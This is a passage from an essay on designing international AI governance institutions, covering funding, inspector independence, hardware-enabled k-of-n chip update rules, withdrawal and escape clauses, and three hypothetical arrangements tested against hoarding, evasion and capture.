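The United States' withdrawal on 22 January 2026 tested the reform. The country had provided nearly a fifth of the WHO's budget and 75% of its funding for work on HIV and sexually transmitted diseases, according to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization*. The WHO expected to have 22% fewer staff by June 2026 than in January 2025. Its head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the organization would have been "in a far worse situation" without the higher dues, as News' *WHO chief calls 2025 a year of stark contrasts* (2026) reported. He had campaigned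 for the increase, but he is probably right, since the members that stayed were paying more.

Members can also fail to pay their dues. The United States owed about $260 million for 2024 and 2025 when it left the World Health Organization, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026). When it joined in 1948, it had reserved the right to withdraw if it gave a year's notice and met its financial obligations for that year. The withdrawal itself was lawful, but the United States defected by leaving those dues unpaid.

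The American departure from the WHO made the Gates Foundation its largest single funder. More than half of the $5.5 billion the foundation gave between 2000 and 2024 went to vaccine projects and polio, according to a study summarised by BMJ Group. These may be excellent uses of the money, but the foundation chose them, and the WHO also considered other, neglected work important. Donors who keep this control may not get the best results. *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, by Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, treats earmarking as a choice between controlling an organisation and letting it perform well.

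An AI inspectorate could pay for all its inspections from dues and build a reserve. If its largest member paid 22% of the dues, as the United States did at the WHO, and then left, a reserve equal to one year's dues would replace that member's dues for about four and a half years. But the reserve would not replace a member's chips.

### Staff

Inspectors paid by their home governments may have two employers to satisfy. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN commission that disarmed Iraq relied mainly on experts lent by governments. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's operations to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The Security Council replaced the commission with one whose inspectors were UN employees and could not take instructions from any government.

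The new arrangement passed a hard test in February 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq. The commission's head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no banned weapons except a few empty chemical munitions. American investigators later confirmed that Iraq had no stockpiles. The inspectors resisted the strongest member, though they could not prevent the invasion. One case can't separate the effect of the employment rules from that of Blix's own character.

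A fixed term of office does not fully protect the head of an international agency from dismissal. In 2000, members of the OPCW, the chemical weapons body, re-elected its director-general, José Bustani, for a term ending in 2005. The United States campaigned against him, and in April 2002 members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful the next year and awarded him compensation, but he already had a successor. The head of an AI agency would be safer if a tribunal had to find misconduct before any dismissal.

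Company influence would probably be a bigger concern than government influence when an AI agency recruits, because many of the people who understand advanced models work for the companies that the agency would inspect. Excluding these people would leave the agency dependent on the companies' explanations. It would be more practical to bar inspectors from examining a former employer and to make them wait a few years before joining a company they have inspected.

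### Experts

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011. People who write its reports declare their financial and professional interests, and the panel can exclude anyone whose interests might compromise their work. The policy distinguishes strong opinions from conflicts of interest, and the panel deals with opinions by balancing the views on its teams.

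Campaigners complained when employees of ExxonMobil and Saudi Aramco served as lead authors on the panel's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. Yet the report concluded that limiting warming to that level with little or no overshoot would require net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050, an inconvenient finding for an oil company. Balanced teams and open review can apparently limit the influence of a few authors with an interest in the result, though nobody knows what the text would have been without them.

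Governments influence the IPCC more directly by approving each summary for policymakers line by line. In 2014 they removed one summary's figures on emissions by country income group. The figures stayed in the full report, which governments accept without rewriting. The UN's AI panel could likewise let governments negotiate a summary while its scientists keep control of the full assessment.

Staggering the terms of the panel's 40 members would prevent a single list from replacing all of them at once. This would only partly solve the problem, because a secretary-general serving five years would still propose someone for every three-year seat.

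### Outside review

The IMF has had an Independent Evaluation Office since 2001. Its director can't join the IMF's regular staff afterwards, which removes one reason to please the staff. In 2011 the office published a review of the years before the 2008 financial crisis, which the IMF had failed to foresee. The reviewers blamed groupthink and "intellectual capture", and found staff reluctant to challenge the authorities in large, rich countries.

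This finding was unusually frank about how a body treated its most powerful members, but it came years after the crisis, and the reviewers could only make recommendations. The IMF's board, whose members represent governments, appoints the director of the reviewers' office and decides what to do about the office's findings.

An AI body would need reviews sooner. Every six months, reviewers could examine a sample of its decisions, including decisions to refuse inspection requests, and publish their findings without the board's permission. They would also need access to unpublished drafts, since staff exposed the altered World Bank ranking by comparing it with the original figures.

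### Rules built into chips

A state that breaks a voting rule may still get what it wants. That would be harder if AI chips could be updated with new rules only when several states had signed them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a "k of n" scheme, in which a chip installs an update only if at least k of n parties approve it. Petrie and colleagues think even the most powerful states could not easily abandon such a system alone, although a state that made its own chips could gradually switch to chips without these controls.

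The number of required signatures has to be high enough to guard against abuse but low enough to avoid paralysis. Suppose nine states each have a 90% chance of signing a necessary repair. A proposal to slow down one state's chips has a 30% chance of approval from each of the other eight, and the target always refuses. If the states decide independently, the results are as follows.

| Signatures needed | Necessary repair passes | Rule against one state passes |
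|---|---|---|
| Five | 99.9% | 6% |
| Six | 99% | 1% |
| All nine | 39% | Never |

Six looks like a good compromise here, but allies that always sign together would make abuse more likely. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. Under a k-of-n rule, a state can block an update alone only if it has more than n − k votes. (They give the figure as n − k, which is one vote too few. If six of nine votes are enough, a state with three votes can't stop the other six.)

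A veto makes bad rules as hard to change as good ones. If every approver must sign, the one most willing to take risks determines how strict the rules can be. A fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective as algorithms improve, and one state could block any attempt to lower it. In the worst case, a state that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could block the fix, leaving only its rivals bound.

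Aarne and Petrie propose that the rules expire. An update might last three months, after which chips would stop working unless the approvers had signed a new one or extended the old one. Expiry keeps a dispute from leaving old rules in force indefinitely, but it also lets any approver with a veto threaten to shut down everyone's chips to get a concession.

They would therefore let a majority of approvers extend the existing rules. With only three approvers, two could still refuse an extension until the third gave in. But if a single approver could extend the rules, a state could publicly sign a new restriction and secretly extend the old rules for its own data centres.

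Two other safeguards would limit abuse, but both have drawbacks. Expired chips could fall back on a restricted set of permitted computations instead of stopping completely. That would make a deadlock less damaging, but Aarne and Petrie consider it very hard to build into early versions. Or the chips could accept only changes that loosened the rules. Users would then have no reason to fear a harsh new rule, but states couldn't add a restriction when they discovered a new danger.

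### Whether the strongest member would stay

All these safeguards limit the member whose departure would hurt an AI body most. Stone's theory implies that a powerful state may refuse to join a body whose rules it can't override in a crisis. The American departure from the WHO makes this a serious objection, even though the United States blamed the agency's handling of COVID-19, not its voting rules. The WHO could carry on with less money, but an AI project might not survive without American chips.

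Intelsat is the best example of a powerful state choosing to share a project it could have built alone. Forethought points out that the United States had the technology and money for its own satellite system. The United States chose partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries' consent for ground stations and radio frequencies. It depends on its allies even more for AI, because they control parts of its chip supply.

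The comparison with Intelsat is weaker on military matters. The American armed forces had their own satellites, so losing a vote at Intelsat did not threaten the country's security. A government could not separate the civilian and military uses of AGI so easily, and it would probably resist any rule that might let other states restrict its defences.

One compromise is to let the strongest member block major decisions but not make them alone. The United States could then be sure that its partners would not release the project's weights against its will, and the partners could be sure that it would not change the model's basic instructions without them. Forethought's two-thirds rule does this if the founders' rule also applies.

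The compromise doesn't solve enforcement, since the United States could still veto its own punishment. Inspectors could at least have the right to publish their findings without a vote. That is much less than equal treatment, but the United States might not join at all if the other founders could punish it.

### Expiry dates

A state may accept limits for five years that it would refuse to accept forever, and US partners may likewise accept American dominance if it is temporary. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives another reason to make the first rules temporary. If AI improved itself fast enough, the first AGI project could in effect become a world government. Its founders would be designing that government before they understood what it had to govern, and they could design a better one later with AGI's help.

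Forethought proposes giving each country a fixed number of votes in the interim. If votes followed population, a country could gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. But fixed votes could become very unfair as populations changed, so members would eventually need to revise them.

Intelsat shows that a temporary arrangement can give way to a fairer one. Its 1964 agreement committed members to negotiating permanent rules, and negotiations began in 1969. The United States tried to prolong the temporary arrangement, but it lost its majority in 1973, and the American company that had managed the system later handed control to Intelsat. Everyone had expected the American technical lead to shrink, but a country that built AGI first might see its lead grow and be less willing to give up power.

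Forethought's draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI's development, or by 2045 if that is sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived, so a government that controlled the committee could delay the deadline. The draft also doesn't specify what happens if members fail to agree. If the temporary rules continued, the United States would have little reason to give up its 52%. If the project dissolved, half its computers would still be on US territory.

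Members could choose the fallback in advance. For example, the American share of the votes could drop to 40% at the deadline unless six founders agreed to another arrangement. The United States would then need its partners' agreement to keep its majority, much as Iran's supporters needed votes to keep UN sanctions lifted.

Even that might not restrain a government that had AGI in its own data centres and no longer needed its partners. The first renegotiation should therefore come before AGI exists, while the United States still depends on the other founders for money and chipmaking equipment.

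## Testing a whole design against all three modes

An agreement needs safeguards against hoarding, evasion and capture at the same time, and a rule that prevents one can make another easier.

### Safeguards that work against each other

If ten states each keep 10,000 chips at home and promise to let the others use them in an emergency, a state that breaks its promise keeps only its own 10,000. If the ten instead put all their chips in one facility under a common manager, hoarding becomes harder because no member can easily hold back its share. But capture becomes far more valuable, because whoever controls the manager directs all 100,000 chips.

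Inspection has a similar side effect. Inspectors learn secrets as they check for violations, which makes the inspectorate worth capturing. A government with a loyal employee there might see into every other member's data centres, much as American intelligence reportedly exploited UN inspections in Iraq. Rules on who employs inspectors therefore need to be stricter when inspectors have more access.

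A veto can stop a majority from switching off a weak member's chips or adding to its duties. It can equally protect a cheater, as Russia's vetoes protected Syria. Drafters could allow vetoes over new obligations but not over fact-finding or penalties already agreed. That boundary would be hard to enforce, because a ruling that an old limit covers a new kind of chip looks much like a new obligation. A government that gave up its veto over such rulings would probably want narrower rules in return.

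### Matching the rules to the problem

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, the political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal offer an influential framework for explaining why states choose such different rules for different institutions. They assume that states design institutions deliberately to solve particular problems, and they compare five features: membership, scope (the issues covered), centralisation (how far a single body does jobs such as collecting information or judging disputes), control (mainly votes and vetoes) and flexibility (how the rules adapt to new circumstances). They offer 16 conjectures, which the table groups by problem.

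| Problem | What states should tend to choose |
|---|---|
| Strong temptation to cheat | Fewer members, more issues, more centralisation |
| Disagreement over who gets what | More members, more issues, more flexibility |
| Many parties | More issues, more centralisation, less control for each party, less flexibility |
| Unequal contributions | Unequal control |
| Doubt about what others are doing | More centralisation |
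| Doubt about what others want | Fewer members |
| Doubt about how the world will change | More centralisation, more vetoes, more flexibility |

The framework measures the temptation to cheat by the smallest discount factor that would sustain cooperation.

The conjectures can conflict. In an AI agreement between the United States and China, both governments would be strongly tempted to cheat, which is a reason to have few members, but they would also quarrel over shares, which is a reason to have more. Koremenos and colleagues suggest using a different feature for each problem. The two governments could keep the membership small and settle the quarrel by adding issues, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did when it offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. But when issues are linked, a dispute over one can end cooperation on the others, so a dispute over tariffs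 might end the inspection of data centres.

Flexibility may also ease the hard bargaining over lasting terms that Fearon described. Koremenos and colleagues cite a formal model in which, under certain conditions, a series of short agreements avoids that bargaining and still deters cheating. An agreement can also loosen its amendment rules over time. Members could amend the Antarctic Treaty only unanimously for its first thirty years, but since then states have been able to press for renegotiation under majority rule. An AI agreement could make the same switch after two or three years.

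Eight case studies, on subjects from NATO's enlargement to prisoners of war, tested the conjectures. In *Rational Design*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) count 37 findings from these studies, of which 25 clearly supported a conjecture and four clearly contradicted one. Conjectures about uncertainty did best, with support in 13 of 14 tests. The conjecture that states restrict membership to deal with cheating did worst, failing in all three cases that examined it. States rarely expel one another, and leaving out the state that causes the harm defeats the purpose. If German factories pollute a river that flows into the Netherlands, the Dutch gain nothing from a treaty without Germany. An AI club that left out China to make enforcement easier would have the same problem.

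These results are encouraging, but the researchers belonged to the project and concentrated on the conjectures most relevant to their own cases. The editors did ask them to look out for failures. Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of "Rational Design"*, objected that the framework includes too little about power. Six of the eight studies involved disagreements over who gets what, which is where a strong state is most likely to impose its preference. He also found "centralisation" too broad, because it covers tasks done by all the members, by a few of them or by independent staff. Assessing the risk of capture requires knowing which of these groups does the work.

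The framework covers only explicit, negotiated arrangements, and most AI arrangements between governments are still informal. *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger, 2016) called rational-design explanations of informal bodies weak and incomplete. The framework is therefore more useful for spotting where a rule doesn't fit a problem than for predicting what the United States and China will sign.

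### When states leave

Strict rules are of little use if they drive members out. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals from formal international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. States carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave, and about half of those that do leave come back. States that leave often have preferences that have diverged from the other members', or are losing power. A declining state has reason to press its demands now, while it still has bargaining power. By the same logic, an AI power that expected its lead to shrink would make its threats early.

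They found no systematic link between tough enforcement and withdrawal. That should reassure drafters who fear that penalties will drive members out, although the states that most dislike penalties may never have joined.

A powerful member can win concessions from an organisation by threatening to leave, even if it never does. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets rules for international mail. It won lower costs and cancelled its withdrawal before the waiting period ended. A right to leave therefore gives large states bargaining power, though it also reassures small states that fear being trapped.

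Notice periods help a little. Helfer reports in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that treaties most often require six or twelve months' notice, and that those with a serious enforcement problem tend to require longer notice. In an AI agreement, a year's notice would keep inspectors in place for longer than the roughly ten months that 100,000 H100s need to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. The partners could use the time to negotiate or prepare.

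A powerful state's exit makes other departures more likely, though one departure doesn't usually set off others. After Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight more countries followed by 2017. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that losing founding members can hasten an organisation's end, although withdrawals in general don't end organisations. But the exit of an economically powerful state seems to help an organisation survive, often because the organisation reforms or the state returns. Relying on that would be rash for a shared AI project whose strongest member would take most of the computing chips when it left.

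### Suspending a duty without leaving

An escape clause lets a state suspend some of its duties without breaking or leaving the agreement. Such clauses are much rarer than withdrawal clauses. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) found that 19% of the agreements in its sample had an escape clause and 70% allowed withdrawal.

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that states should have to pay a fee to use the escape clause. If the fee is too low, states will use the clause constantly, and if it is too high, they will abandon the agreement when a real emergency comes. The repeated game gives a rough range for the fee. At a discount factor of 0.8, cheating gains a state 2 in an ordinary period and loses it future cooperation worth 8, so it complies. If a rare emergency raises the gain from cheating to 12, a state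 without an escape clause cheats and the agreement ends. With a clause, it can suspend its duties for a period, pay its partners the fee and return. The fee must be above 2, or the state would use the clause in ordinary periods, and below 8, or it would do better to cheat.

Weak verification narrows that range. If the partners catch only half of all one-period breaches, a secret breach loses the state 4 on average, so the fee has to be below 4. If they catch only a quarter, no fee works, because a secret breach then loses the state only as much as the lowest useful fee.

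Governments restricting trade have favored the legal route that didn't require compensation. The main escape clause in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade required a country to compensate the exporters it harmed. Antidumping duties, which a government imposes on imports it says are priced unfairly low, had no such requirement. Bown (2002) reports that between 1987 and 1994 governments used the escape clause for 18 measures and imposed more than 700 antidumping measures. If an AI agreement required compensation for emergency suspensions but not for national security exemptions, governments would probably use the exemptions far more often.

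A loose clause can still be worth having. *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (Kucik and Reinhardt, 2008) found that states with antidumping laws were more likely to join the World Trade Organization, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs. The result held after accounting for the possibility that states adopted such laws because they were joining.

Human rights treaties are a less encouraging precedent, because their procedure for formally suspending rights in emergencies did least to restrain the governments that most needed watching. Helfer describes research showing that, between 1976 and 2007, the states most likely to use this procedure were stable democracies, where courts and voters could hold the government to account. Another study found that autocracies, unlike democracies, violated more rights during declared emergencies.

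Escape clauses are riskier in AI agreements than in trade agreements because a country can remove an emergency tariff but cannot count on undoing a training run once the weights have spread. They therefore suit duties such as giving advance notice or lending computing power, but would be dangerous in a ban on training superintelligence, where a single exception could defeat the whole agreement.

### Three imaginary arrangements

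The same questions can expose weak points in very different designs. Consider these three:

- **A two-state pact.** The United States and China must declare in advance every training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, and a joint secretariat checks their chip logs. Neither has to limit its training.
- **A ten-state club.** The members pool 100,000 H100-equivalents. Votes follow contributions, and most decisions need a simple majority. The largest member contributes 40% of the chips, may use 40% and hosts 60%.
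- **A universal body.** Any state may join and has one vote. The body collects incident reports and sets safety standards by a two-thirds majority. It has no chips or inspectors, and donors pay for much of its work.

| | Two-state pact | Ten-state club | Universal body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest defector | A leading AI company, perhaps without its government's knowledge | The largest member | A rich state that funds the secretariat |
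| Cheapest way to defect | Split a large run or move part of it abroad | Put its own work ahead of its partners' | Supply the experts who draft the standards |
| First visible sign | Many runs just below the threshold | Partners wait longer for computing time | Most drafts come from one country |
| Safeguard that matters most | Count related runs together and check the logs | A fixed formula for computing time and a shared log | Compulsory dues and independent technical staff |
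| What that safeguard costs | Exposure of training methods and schedules | Exposure of members' plans, slower response in an emergency | Higher dues, and perhaps the richest member |

These are judgements, and a reader with different facts could reasonably fill in some cells differently.

**The pact** is most vulnerable to evasion. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach the threshold. It would be far easier for a company to split its work into five runs of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, each below the threshold, and combine the results. The company has more reason to do this than its government, which also wants warning of the other side's runs. If part of the work moves to Malaysia or Thailand, the two governments will need help from a country outside the pact. An article in War on the Rocks makes this point about a similar agreement, treating it as a simplified case because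 other states host so many of the relevant chips.

Neither government can capture the secretariat alone, but each might paralyse it, so the staff should be able to report a discrepancy without both governments' consent. The only penalty readily available is for the wronged side to stop declaring its own training runs, which would end the pact. Still, the pact requires little of either state, since both can keep training. It looks workable as long as both value being warned of the other's runs more than the chance to surprise the other.

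**The club** has more to lose. If its largest member wanted only more computing power, a shut-off that worked a third of the time would be enough to deter it from seizing the chips it hosts. But that member could quietly give its own jobs priority, raising its share of computing time from 40% to 50% and gaining the equivalent of 10,000 chips. Its partners would be unlikely to shut down the pool over job scheduling.

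The largest member needs only two average-sized partners to win an ordinary vote, so an ordinary vote should not be enough to change the formula for sharing computing time. A change could require the support of seven of the ten members as well as a majority of votes. A shared log would let everyone compare waiting times and would make it harder to run forbidden work on the pool. To limit what the log reveals, members could publish the hours used and keep the purpose of each job confidential. That would settle complaints about the queue, but inspectors would still have to check what the jobs were.

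**The universal body** owns little that anyone could steal, but it is vulnerable to capture, and a donor doesn't need to buy votes to capture it. If 120 states attend a meeting, 80 must support a standard. Writing the draft they vote on is easier than winning over 80 governments, and many of them will have nobody able to check the draft. A leading AI state could also file incident reports with little detail, and the staff would have no way to test them.

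Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *The basic set up*, describe a tension between scale and community in every international organisation. Guey and colleagues find the same trade-off in AI governance, where clubs stay small to remain cohesive, while open bodies include more members but share fewer values. The universal body is therefore best suited to tasks where members have little reason to cheat, such as agreeing on a format for incident reports. States could also nest a stricter pact inside it, as the planners of the North American trade agreement did by making it conform to world trade rules.

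### How one fact can change the verdict

Lowering the pact's threshold from 10²⁷ to 10²⁵ FLOP would cover many more models, but it would also make secret sites worthwhile, because 10,000 hidden H100s could reach the threshold in a month instead of eight years. The most likely defector would be a government, since a company would struggle to hide such a site from its own authorities. Checking the logs of declared data centres would no longer be enough, so each side would have to allow short-notice inspections of buildings that might turn out to be military. These inspections would expose much more secret information, and the pact still couldn't reliably provide the earlier warning that the lower threshold was meant to give.

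A longer technological lead creates a different problem, because it makes cheating more rewarding. In the repeated game, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 60% chance that cheating wins a temporary lead, cooperation survives if the lead lasts twelve periods but fails if it lasts thirteen. A pact that only requires warning is less vulnerable, since hiding a training run is less likely to win a lead when both sides may train openly. But a state that already expected its lead to last would have little reason to sign.

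In the club, a longer lead would make sole control of the pool more attractive. If it doubled the value of each seized chip to the largest member, the shut-off would have to work two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. Jumping the queue would no longer be the main worry. The members would do better to cut the largest member's hosted share from 60% to 40%, but the shut-off would still have to work half the time.

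The universal body would change most if it gained the power to license large training runs. States would then have a reason to buy votes in it, and the leading AI states would probably demand extra votes or a veto before they joined. If the other members refused, the leading states might stay out, and the body couldn't license most large runs. If the other members agreed, the leading states could block decisions against themselves.
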